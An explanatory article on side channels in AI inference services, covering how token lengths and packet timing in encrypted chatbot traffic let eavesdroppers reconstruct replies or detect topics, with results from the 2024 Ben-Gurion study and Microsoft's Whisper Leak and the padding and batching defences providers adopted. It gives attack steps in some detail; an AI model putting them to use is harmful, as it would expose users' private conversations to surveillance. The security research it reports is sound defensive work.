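# Side channels in AI inference services and accelerator hardware

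## How AI models are served, and what a side channel is

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the timing or size of a message, from which someone can infer secret data. Cryptography researchers first studied such signals in devices that hold encryption keys. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, still ties the term to cryptosystems, and lists timing, power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and sound as things an attacker could exploit. Suppose a secret key decides which of two branches of a calculation a chip runs, and one branch takes slightly longer. Someone who times enough operations can then work out bits of the key without ever reading it, as IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview from the engineers' association, explains.

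Systems that run AI models have the same weakness, but the secrets they can leak are different. Companies run large language models on servers and send the replies over the internet, and some people run smaller models on their own computers. In both cases, engineers have tuned the software for speed, and the time it takes, the amount of data it sends and the parts of memory it accesses can all depend on the text it is processing. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, therefore defines side channels more broadly than NIST does, as indirect leakage through system behaviour such as timing, memory use and patterns of input and output.

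Two other kinds of failure can look like side channels from the outside. In a direct data leak, the system exposes the data itself, as when a bug shows one customer another customer's chat history, so nobody has to infer anything. In a break of the encryption, the attacker recovers the key or finds a flaw in the cipher and reads the messages. A side channel can exist while the encryption holds and every access check works as designed. The boundary is sometimes unclear. If one program leaves data in GPU local memory (a small scratchpad on the graphics chip) and another program reads it, that is close to a direct leak, but people usually discuss it alongside side channels because nobody meant that memory to carry data between programs.

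### From a prompt to a streamed reply

When someone types a question about a medical symptom into a chatbot, the service first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study of chatbot traffic, used an average of 4.52 characters per token. At that rate, a 100-character question would be about 22 tokens.

The model then works in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt, usually in a single pass, and produces the first token of the reply. In *decoding* it produces the rest one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next step. The basic method can't skip ahead, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 steps, and the total time grows roughly in line with its length.

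Each step needs information about all the earlier text. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how much a later token should draw on this one, and the value is the information it draws. The server stores keys and values in the *KV cache* to avoid computing them again at every step. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and each decoding step reads the cache and adds one entry per layer. The cache holds no readable text, but a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same words produce the same entries for that opening.

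The KV cache is also very large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how servers manage it, give its size in bytes for one request as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of "heads" in each layer that store their own keys and values, D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, L is 80, H is 8, D is 128 and b is 2, which works out at 320 KiB for every token. A prompt of 128,000 tokens or so needs about 40 GiB, and a hundred simultaneous requests of a quarter that length need close to 1 TiB. A single GPU has somewhere between 40 and 192 GB of memory, and the model itself has to fit in there too.

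Operators have strong reasons to economise, and they also want to save time. *InferScale* (2026), a paper on faster serving, reports that prefill is a major part of the *time to first token*, the delay before the reply begins. Prefill's attention work, in which tokens draw on earlier ones, grows with the square of the prompt's length. Decoding does little arithmetic per step but has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory repeatedly, so memory speed tends to be the limit. Prefix caching shortens prefill by skipping the opening of a prompt if the server has already processed it. Speculative decoding speeds up decoding by guessing several tokens with little computation and having the main model check them together. Both techniques make the speed of a reply depend on the content of the text.

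Chatbots *stream* their replies, sending the text piece by piece as the model produces it, because most people would rather start reading at once than wait for the complete reply. The pieces vary a lot in size. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that 21 of the 28 hosted models they tested sent about one token per message, while two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time.

### What encryption leaves visible

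Those messages cross the internet under TLS, the standard encryption of web traffic. The user's device and the server first agree on a secret key, then encrypt everything they send with it. Anyone in between sees scrambled bytes, but can count them. As McDonald and Bar Or write it, leaving compression aside,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant overhead.

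An eavesdropper can compare token lengths without knowing C. Suppose a service sends one token per message and wraps every token in the same formatting. If one encrypted message is three bytes longer than the next, its token is also three bytes longer, or three characters in plain English text.

A block cipher works on chunks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, and can pad a message to fill the last chunk, which hides its exact length. But AES-GCM and ChaCha20, which the current version of TLS uses, encrypt data of any length without rounding it up. *RFC 9846* (2026), the IETF's standard for that version, defines the length of each encrypted record as the length of the content, plus any padding, one byte for the content type, and whatever the cipher adds.

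Padding is the part the sender controls. It consists of meaningless zeros that TLS encrypts along with the content, so an observer who sees only the total can't directly tell how much of it is filler. The amount of padding has to vary to be useful, because adding the same ten bytes to every message only makes C larger. The specification makes padding optional and leaves the amount for others to decide, and a lot of software hasn't added any. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, does not pad by default, according to *TLS1.3 record padding*, a 2022 message on a Java developers' mailing list. Linux's built-in TLS code did not support padding when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed a patch to add it.

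This leakage is a known limitation of TLS rather than a bug. The IETF acknowledges that observers can learn things from the length and timing of encrypted packets, and that strong defences would probably add delay and traffic. If the model pauses before a token, the packet leaves late, and encryption doesn't hide the delay.

### Processor caches and GPUs

Other signals stay inside the machine. When a processor needs data from main memory, it waits about 100 nanoseconds, according to Li and colleagues, which is long enough for hundreds of simple operations. So it keeps copies of recently used data in a much faster memory, the processor cache. If the data is there (a *hit*), it arrives quickly, and if it isn't (a *miss*), the processor has to fetch it from slower memory. The cache is small, so new data keeps pushing out old data. Programs on the same machine often share part of it, and any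 program can time its own memory accesses. If a piece of shared memory, such as a common software library, loads unusually fast, some program used it recently. If a program's own data has become slow to load, something else has pushed it out. The operating system stops programs from reading each other's private memory, but it doesn't hide these differences in speed. According to IEEE's overview, such leaks can even cross between virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out on shared hardware.

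A GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. The main processor sends it *kernels* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), which are small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Many copies of a kernel run at once on different parts of the data. Generating a single token takes a long sequence of kernels, layer after layer, and their order and size follow from the model's design. Users can share a GPU in two ways. Usually one copy of a model serves many customers, and the server batches their requests so that one decoding step yields the next token for each of them. With continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch between steps. Different users' separate programs can also run on the same GPU, either in turns or side by side. Their kernels then compete for the chip's memory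 and caches, and one user's work can slow down another's.

### Attackers and what they are after

What an attacker can measure depends on where they are. A *network observer* is on the path between the user and the service, such as an internet provider, a government agency with access to one, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi as the user. They see only the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets. They don't need an account with the AI company, and the company can't detect them if they only listen.

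Another customer of the same service, or *tenant*, can't see the victim's packets but can send requests and time the answers. These timings are informative if the service reuses work between customers or if one customer's requests delay another's. The attacker can choose requests to test guesses, but the requests and answers usually travel over the internet, which adds noise to the timings.

A *co-resident attacker* runs an ordinary program on the same machine or processor as the victim. This position reveals by far the most detail, down to single memory accesses, but the attacker first has to get the program there. In a data centre, that may mean getting it onto one particular machine among thousands. On a personal computer, any installed app could be the attacker, and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how to reconstruct the output of a locally run model from cache traces. A customer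 who rents part of a cloud GPU also belongs in this group, because they can run their own code on the hardware as well as send prompts.

Attacks also differ in the secrets they target. The most obvious is the user's text, which is all or part of the prompt or reply. An attacker may instead learn only a fact about the user or the request, such as the topic of a conversation or the language of a translation, but even that can be enough to do harm. In its blog post on the *Whisper Leak* research, Microsoft gives the example of governments that might look for people who ask about protests, banned material, elections or journalism. A third target is the design of the model, including how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. The victim is then the developer, who may have spent a great deal on that design and want to keep it from competitors.

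### Precision, recall and the area under the curve

Some attacks guess a fact about a conversation, such as whether it is about a given topic, rather than recover its text. They normally use a classifier, a program that scores how likely each conversation is to be a match. The attacker picks a cut-off and flags every conversation that scores above it. Researchers measure how well this works using *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are real matches, and *recall*, the share of real matches that the attacker flags.

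Suppose 100 conversations are ranked by score, and the 4 that are about the topic come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th.

| Conversations flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Top 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Top 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more people. To judge the classifier without choosing one cut-off, researchers plot precision against recall at every cut-off and take the *area under the precision-recall curve*, or AUPRC. A common way to estimate it is to average the precision at each true case in the ranking. Here, the average of 100%, 100%, 75% and 40% is about 79%. A perfect ranking scores 100%. Random guessing scores roughly the share of true cases in the data, which is 4% in this example but would be 50% if half the conversations were about the topic.

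That last point matters when reading published results, because precision falls sharply when what an attacker is looking for is rare. With the top 4 flagged, the classifier above catches three quarters of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 of the 96 others. At the same error rates, on traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic, it would raise about 104 false alarms for each 0.75 true hits, and its precision would drop from 75% to about 0.7%. McDonald and Bar Or tested their classifiers on data with almost as many target conversations as others, then separately estimated precision at 10,000 to 1. Microsoft cautions that those estimates are projections from test data and that real-world performance would depend on actual traffic.

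## Reading chatbot replies from the lengths of encrypted tokens

In March 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that someone who intercepts a chatbot's encrypted replies can often guess their content from packet sizes. They tried to recover the text itself, sentence by sentence, and not only its topic. McDonald and Bar Or list the attack among the work their own study of chatbot traffic builds on.

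The attacker passively observes network traffic. The method works on replies because they arrive token by token. It doesn't work on prompts, which are sent all at once, so their packets show roughly how long the whole prompt is but not the length of each word. Replies often reveal the user's question, since some repeat it before answering and refusals usually name what the chatbot won't help with.

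### From packets to token lengths

The attacker first has to separate the reply from the other traffic on the connection, which they can filter by the server's known internet address and by protocol. ChatGPT's website used QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic, while Microsoft's Copilot used ordinary TLS connections. To find where a reply begins and ends, the attacker can chat with the same service and compare their own packets with the text on their screen. Weiss and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent a fixed 4,200 bytes of other data before each reply, and that the message size jumped by 71 bytes at the end.

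All four services on which they tested the attack re-sent the whole reply so far with each new token, so the messages grew steadily. The growth from one message to the next is the length of the new token:

t_i = |m_i| − |m_{i−1}|

Here m_i is the message that delivers the i-th token, |m_i| is its size in bytes, and t_i is the token's length in characters. If three successive messages are 640, 645 and 653 bytes long, the last two tokens are five and eight characters long.

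When a long message is split across packets, the attacker has to put the pieces back together before subtracting. A QUIC packet from ChatGPT held at most 1,200 bytes, including a 28-byte header, which left 1,172 for the message. A 2,500-byte message therefore arrived as two full packets and a third packet of 184 bytes (2,500 − 2 × 1,172 + 28).

Other services send each token on its own, and the attacker only has to subtract a fixed overhead h from each packet:

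t_i = |packet_i| − h

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a March 2024 post, shows how packet sizes reveal token lengths. Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company that also runs AI models for developers through a service called Workers AI. Its engineers asked a Llama 2 model about Portugal and recorded the traffic. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried "Port", and the second was 93 bytes and carried "ug". Subtracting the token's length from either packet's size leaves 91 bytes of overhead, so a 97-byte packet would contain a six-character token. An attacker who can't see the text can work out the overhead by using the service themselves or by assuming that the smallest packet holds a single character.

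### From lengths to text

Suppose the chatbot replies, "I need more details about your rash." Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually attach the space before a word to the word itself. "Need" and "more" then have five characters each and "details" has eight. The whole sentence becomes

1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1

where the last 1 is the full stop. The "I" also has length 1, because no space comes before it at the start of a reply. Anywhere else, even "a" has a space in front and counts as two characters, so a token of length 1 is almost certainly punctuation.

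Weiss and colleagues used this to cut a reply into segments of about a sentence each. They split the sequence at every token of length 1, and since they couldn't tell a comma from a full stop, they merged any piece of fewer than ten tokens with the next one. (Strictly applied, this rule would join the eight-token sentence about the rash to the one after it, but their illustration keeps the two apart.) The start of a numbered list is recognisable because a colon with a blank line after it, then "1" and a full stop, gives the lengths 3, 1, 1. The program moves those tokens to the start of the next segment.

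The lengths alone don't determine the words. In the paper's illustration, the attack turns the sequence above into "I need some details about your rash", which fits just as well because "some" and "more" are equally long. The number of possibilities multiplies with each unknown word. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second, can be completed grammatically in at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways. (The paper gives 795,600, a multiplication error.) The average sentence in their data had 17.5 tokens.

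Most of those combinations are things nobody would write, and a language model is good at identifying the likely ones. Weiss and colleagues used T5, a Google model designed to turn one sequence into another, as in translation. They added symbols for token lengths to its vocabulary, such as `_5` for a token of five characters, and trained it further to translate lengths into English. Training examples were easy to make without labeling by hand, because any chatbot reply can be split with a public tokenizer to get the matching lengths.

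They trained two T5 models. One translates the opening segment from its token lengths alone, and the other translates each later segment using both its lengths and the text guessed for the previous segment. If the previous segment was about applying an itch cream, the next may well be about how often to use it. The drawback is that a wrong guess also becomes context for the next segment. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, in their *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* (2024), specify a larger version of T5 for openings and a smaller one for the rest. Each model produces several candidate translations, and the attacker keeps the one the model considers most probable.

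Chatbots also reuse phrasing. Many ChatGPT replies of the time began with "Certainly!" or a disclaimer about being an AI language model, and replies to recipe requests tended to have similar introductions. An attacker can learn these patterns from public collections of chats or by paying for an account. Weiss and colleagues compare this to a known-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which the attacker already has some of the original text.

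The attack succeeds mostly because of these habits. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same kind of model on ordinary web text, it succeeded on 5% of opening segments, compared with about 53% after training on the chatbot's own replies. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo the list of lengths with instructions and a worked example, but no special training, and its success rate was 0.07%.

### What counted as a success

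Those percentages depend on how close a guess has to be. Requiring the exact words would be too strict, because a reconstruction can replace "important" with "potential" and still expose a conversation about divorce. Weiss and colleagues therefore ran each original segment and its reconstruction through a small language model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, or vector. They then measured how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This measure, the cosine similarity, is

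φ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two vectors. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical sentences score 1. They counted anything above 0.5 as a success and anything above 0.9 as a very accurate reconstruction.

Their published examples show how loose the lower threshold is:

| Subject of the original | Subject of the reconstruction | φ | Counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression in young adults | The same, word for word | 1.00 | Yes |
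| Alcohol's effect on liver function | Alcohol's effect on sleep patterns | 0.66 | Yes |
| Foods that help with mental focus and productivity | Foods that help with weight loss and inflammation | 0.53 | Yes |
| Strategies for team leaders | Strategies for film studios | 0.44 | No |

In the third case, an eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about food but would be wrong about why. The second case illustrates the underlying problem. "Liver" is as long as "sleep" and "function" is as long as "patterns", so nothing in the packets distinguishes the two versions. As Cloudflare points out, the attacker also cannot check a guess against the real text, so a badly wrong reconstruction can look as plausible as a perfect one.

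Weiss and colleagues chose the similarity threshold of 0.5 by their own judgement in their March 2024 preprint, then ran a survey before the conference version came out in August. They took 50 pairs of original and reconstructed sentences, with similarities spread evenly from 0.3 to 1, and asked 100 people on Prolific whether each reconstruction revealed the content or topic of the original. The share of yes votes rose steadily with similarity, and most participants saw a breach of privacy once similarity passed about 0.5.

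This gives the threshold some support, but survey respondents judged whether the original was revealed "in any way", which is a lenient standard. A reconstruction could meet it by exposing something about the reply without getting the subject right.

### Results on 10,000 replies

The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations with OpenAI's models. Weiss and colleagues used the first reply from each of the roughly 570,000 conversations about general questions, setting aside 10,000 replies for testing. Training took about two days for the opening model and ten for the other, on a type of graphics card that a small research group can afford.

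| Part of the reply | φ above 0.5 | φ above 0.9 | Exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| First five segments | 39% | 14% | 3% |
| Whole reply | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of first segments and inferred the topic of 53%. The abstract describes these as figures for responses, but for whole replies they are 9% and 38%. The first segment matters more than its length suggests because it often restates the question. It is also the easiest to guess because chatbots use the most stock phrases there. When the attack got the first segment roughly right, with a similarity above 0.6, it generally succeeded on the rest of the reply too.

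The preprint reported slightly higher figures, 29% and 55%, which Cloudflare and the press quoted. For the final version, the researchers removed test prompts that shared their first eight words with a training prompt or contained all the same words as one. Without this step, a model can score well partly by reproducing answers from its training data. Something else must also have changed, because the share of whole replies with a similarity above 0.9 rose from 5.5% to 8.8%.

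The 29% figure is the share of first segments above the 0.9 threshold. In the preprint, only about 14% of first segments matched the original character for character. Ars Technica overstated the results in a report that Ben-Gurion University carries on its website, describing the 29% as responses recovered with perfect word accuracy.

The attack also did much worse on subjects outside its training data. Weiss and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts on topics missing from a large sample of UltraChat, then tried to reconstruct the replies. The success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 28%. Yisroel Mirsky, who led the research, told Ars Technica that the attack was very good at common questions, such as those about history or requests for advice, but struggled with arbitrary content such as the solution to a puzzle. Microsoft, one of the affected companies, said the attack was unlikely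 to predict specific details like names.

Cloudflare's engineers tried the attack with a notebook of code from the researchers. They could reproduce its examples, but accuracy "varied immensely" when they used other replies and other language models. They gave no numbers, so it's hard to say how far this goes beyond the drop that Weiss and colleagues measured. But it fits other evidence that an attacker needs to train on the chatbot they are targeting and the kind of question they want to detect. Someone who wanted to find people asking about abortion, for example, could prepare by collecting thousands of replies on that subject.

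### Tests on captured traffic

The results so far assume that the attacker knows the length of every token. Weiss and colleagues captured real traffic and found three exceptions. Microsoft's Copilot sent other data of varying length along with the first token, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens. ChatGPT sometimes grouped tokens, depending on the time of day, and it sent the first two as one about 80% of the time. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, sent all tokens in pairs.

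The researchers trained new models to handle each of these. The table gives the models' success rates on first segments, where success again means φ above 0.5. "Quiet" means night-time traffic without the irregular grouping, and "busy" means daytime traffic with it.

| Service | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Customised versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's marketplace | 53% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 41% | 30% |
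| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% | 36% |
| OpenAI's API | 18% | 18% |

The models had trained only on OpenAI's replies, so the Copilot result shows that an attack built for one chatbot can work on another. Attackers could therefore share a finished tool instead of each building their own, which makes the attack more practical. But the tool the researchers released takes token lengths as input, and users have to extract these from the traffic themselves. The researchers explain that every company formats its traffic a little differently and keeps changing the format.

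Sending tokens in pairs was a fairly effective defence, though OpenAI may not have intended it as one. An observer who sees a pair totalling ten characters can't tell whether the tokens were five and five, four and six or some other split. In these tests, pairing cut the success rate to about a third of its best level. The share of first segments above 0.9 fell even further, to 5%.

All of these figures may be a little too high, because the researchers probably didn't repeat the tests after removing the overlapping prompts. The figures are identical in the preprint and the final paper.

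### Exposed services and Cloudflare's padding

Weiss and colleagues examined the traffic of more than a dozen services. They marked ChatGPT, OpenAI's marketplace and API, Copilot and Anthropic's Claude as vulnerable, along with writing and office tools from Notion, ClickUp, Writesonic, TextCortex and CKSource. The preprint also included Cloudflare's Workers AI. They listed Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly vulnerable. They did not flag two services, GitHub Copilot and Google's Bard (by then renamed Gemini). According to Ars Technica, Gemini was not vulnerable because it sent tokens in large batches.

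The researchers began contacting the companies on 1 February 2024 and went public on 14 March. They report that the companies acknowledged the problem and fixed it within the first month, except for Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource, which didn't answer repeated messages over six weeks. But when the research became public, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI and Cloudflare had added padding in the previous 48 hours, and quoted Microsoft as saying it would address the problem with an update.

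Weiss and colleagues had suggested three defences: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, and sending the complete reply at once. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the chatbot feel slower. Cloudflare chose padding and added it to the message before encryption, rather than using TLS's own padding feature. Workers AI sends each token in a structured record with named fields, so the engineers added a field called "p" that contains a string of random length. Software that reads these records ignores the extra field, so customers didn't have to change anything.

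In Cloudflare's sample of the new format, the token " a" has two characters, counting the leading space, and 29 characters of padding, for a total of 31. The token " southern" has nine characters and two of padding, for a total of 11. The message for the shorter token is therefore 20 bytes longer, and an eavesdropper can no longer find a token's length by subtracting a fixed overhead from the message size.

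The company also added padding to AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to other AI providers and returns their replies. This protects replies between Cloudflare and the customer even if the original provider hasn't fixed its own systems. Cloudflare wrote that an attacker "essentially loses the required input signal", but McDonald and Bar Or later found that random padding was only a partial defence against attacks that look for a topic. Cloudflare also said it had seen no malicious use of the attack, though it couldn't have detected a passive eavesdropper.

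The 2024 method no longer works as published against many of its original targets, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added further defences in 2025. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by then combined batching with padding. OpenAI's API had replaced its fixed pairs of tokens with groups of varying size, which a model trained on pairs can't handle. But many companies build their own chatbots on top of these services, and their software often splits the text up again and sends it to users one token at a time. This exposes the token lengths on the connection to the user, whatever defences the AI company uses.

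Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that reconstructs both prompts and replies. It searches a database of example conversations with the same application for those with the most similar traffic, then has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths. They report an average success rate of 95%, with the same threshold of 0.5. This is far higher than the 2024 result, but the tests used medical and legal questions that followed a set structure. In the medical tests, the retrieved examples already had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the real reply and 0.94 to the real prompt. When the material is this uniform, an attacker can pass the threshold without recovering much that is specific to the user.

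## Identifying topics and activities from encrypted AI traffic

Identifying the topic of an encrypted conversation is easier than reconstructing its text from token lengths. An eavesdropper can compare the overall traffic pattern of a reply with known examples, without working out any of the words. This can succeed even when a service sends tokens in groups, a practice that seriously weakened the method of Weiss and colleagues.

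In the *Whisper Leak* study, which Microsoft released in November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise one topic from the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. The attack relies on similar questions getting similar replies. Asked whether money laundering is illegal, most chatbots will say yes, define it and describe the penalties. The wording varies between replies more than the length and structure do.

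### Training a classifier on one topic

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, ranging from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to questions about the legal history of the ban. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, which gave them about 10,000 target conversations per model. For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from a public collection of Quora posts and sent each one once. They also inserted extra spaces at random to make every request different, because a provider might otherwise have reused stored results for the repeated questions and answered them unusually fast.

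For each reply, the researchers recorded the size of every encrypted message and the time since the previous one. A recording might begin with 95 bytes, then 93 bytes 20 milliseconds later, then 97 bytes after another 35 milliseconds.

The researchers tried three types of classifier. LightGBM builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and it takes little compute to run. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. DistilBERT is a small language model, so the researchers converted each conversation's traffic into a text-like string of symbols. They divided the sizes into 50 ranges and the times into another 50, and gave each range its own symbol. They trained every classifier on sizes alone, on times alone and on both together.

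In each trial they left 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the training data and tested the classifier on those. They ran five trials with different random splits and reported the median.

### Results for 28 models

The main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), on which random guessing would score about 50% here. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but in their table only 12 did, and one scored exactly 98.0%. The table has 17 models above 97%. They also project 100% precision for 17 models when an attacker settles for catching 5–20% of the target conversations.

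The table shows selected results. The last two columns are projections for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering.

| Model | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
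| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Packet sizes mattered more than timing for most models. With Mistral Large, the LSTM reached 100.0% on sizes and 64.3% on times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 78.5% on sizes and 83.4% on times, probably because it packed so many tokens into each message that individual sizes revealed little.

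Grouping tokens didn't reliably protect a service. Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens per message and was still among the easiest targets, while Nova Pro sent one at a time and was among the hardest. How a company serves a model has a large effect. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4% when Microsoft did, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% at OpenAI and 89.7% at Microsoft. The paper doesn't establish what caused these differences.

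### Whether the 100% precision figure holds up

The most striking claim in the study is that an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about a topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. At that ratio,

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

where r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Because f is multiplied by 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on how accurately the researchers could measure a very small false-alarm rate.

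The paper doesn't say how many unrelated conversations were in the test set. Its description of the split even assigns all of them to training and validation, which would leave none to test on. If the researchers held out 20% of them, as they did with the target phrasings, there were about 2,340. One false alarm among 2,340 is a rate of 0.043%, and at 50% recall the formula then gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 0.00043) ≈ 10.5%

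The paper lists this exact value for four models at 50% recall. Three false alarms would give 3.8% and four would give 2.8%, both of which also appear in the paper's table. At 10% recall, one false alarm would give 2.3%, which the paper lists for another four models. The 2,340 is still an inference, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the study's public code could confirm the figure.

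In a test this small, precision at 50% recall is 100% if there are no false alarms and at most 10.5% if there are any. That explains why Qwen2.5 Plus's precision drops so suddenly in the table above.

The test produced no false alarms among 2,340 unrelated conversations, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.13% of unrelated conversations, about one test of this size in twenty would show no false alarms by luck. At that rate and 20% recall, with one conversation in 10,000 on the target topic, precision would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8), so the published "100%" is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 1.5% upwards. Showing with the same 95% confidence that precision was at least 50% would have required a test on about 150,000 unrelated conversations with no false alarms. These limits are calculated from the published figures and do not appear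 in the paper.

The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. They included questions about where rainbows occur most often and which coding bootcamps are best. Real traffic would also contain questions closer to the target, such as ones about tax evasion. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting their projections conservatively, but they think the risk is real because the results were similar across so many models.

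They also argue that a determined attacker could do better than they did. In a larger test on GPT-4o with 121,111 conversations, scores kept rising as they added training data, especially for the DistilBERT-based classifier. They didn't test longer conversations, which would give an attacker more data.

An attacker could also watch the same person repeatedly. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of target conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of others, and 1 user in 10,000 asks about the topic every time. After one flagged conversation, the odds that the user is one of these people are only about 1 to 50. If the classifier also flags the user's next conversation, the odds rise to about 4 to 1. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often wouldn't be. For example, a law student who regularly asks about financial crime could trigger several in a row.

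### Padding, token batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. To test random padding, they captured new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service with the padding switched on and off. They simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic to match what an observer would have seen.

| Defence | Model | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
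| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each message |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in bursts |
| Fake packets | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding hides the length of each token but not the timing or number of messages. Random padding also averages out over a long reply. Suppose a service adds a random 0 to 30 bytes to each of 300 messages. The padding will typically total within about 150 bytes of 4,500, so an observer who subtracts 4,500 from the size of the reply can estimate the average token length to within about half a character.

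Batching worked much better on most of the other models in the simulation, and the researchers concluded that batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. They couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Alibaba's real service is a reason for caution, because it already sent more than four tokens per message and the attack still scored 99% against it.

Adding fake packets does not slow the text down. The simulated server sent about two for every real packet, at random intervals and similar in size to the real ones. The effect varied widely between models. For a classifier that used only packet sizes, the score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini but went from 81.0% to 81.7% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The strongest known protection is to send packets of equal size at a fixed rate, but that uses a lot of bandwidth and slows down the reply.

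With padding, LightGBM's score dropped from 97.5% to 92.9%. The drop seems small, and 92.9% is still far better than guessing. It is also higher than the 91.3% that LightGBM scored on unpadded traffic from the same service in the 28-model test. The two sets of traffic may have differed in ways other than padding, including the share of target conversations. The effect of padding is hard to judge because the two unpadded scores differ by 6.2 points, more than the 4.6-point drop measured with padding.

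Microsoft, on the other hand, considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The earlier results give this view some support. At 10,000 to 1, the four models with an AUPRC between 90% and 94% had a projected precision of only 0.4–1.5% at 20% recall, so at least 98 out of 100 flags would be false. That would make the attack nearly useless to someone who planned to act on each flag. But a flagged conversation would still be 40 to 150 times as likely as a random one to be about the topic, which could help an agency decide whom to watch more closely. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives precision figures for padded traffic, so there is no direct evidence for Microsoft's conclusion. The paper also limits that conclusion to current attack techniques.

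### Who fixed the problem

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Microsoft rated the problem moderate in severity and fixed it for the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service.

OpenAI's fix adds a field called "obfuscation" to each piece of a streamed reply and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this approach, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". All three resemble the padding that Cloudflare introduced in 2024.

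McDonald and Bar Or report that some other providers declined to act, for various reasons, and that several never answered despite repeated messages. They don't name any of them. The tested models came from 11 companies, and the seven not listed as having fixed the problem are Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. It isn't clear which of these refused and which were silent. (The paper says that the researchers notified 28 providers, which may be a mix-up with the 28 models.)

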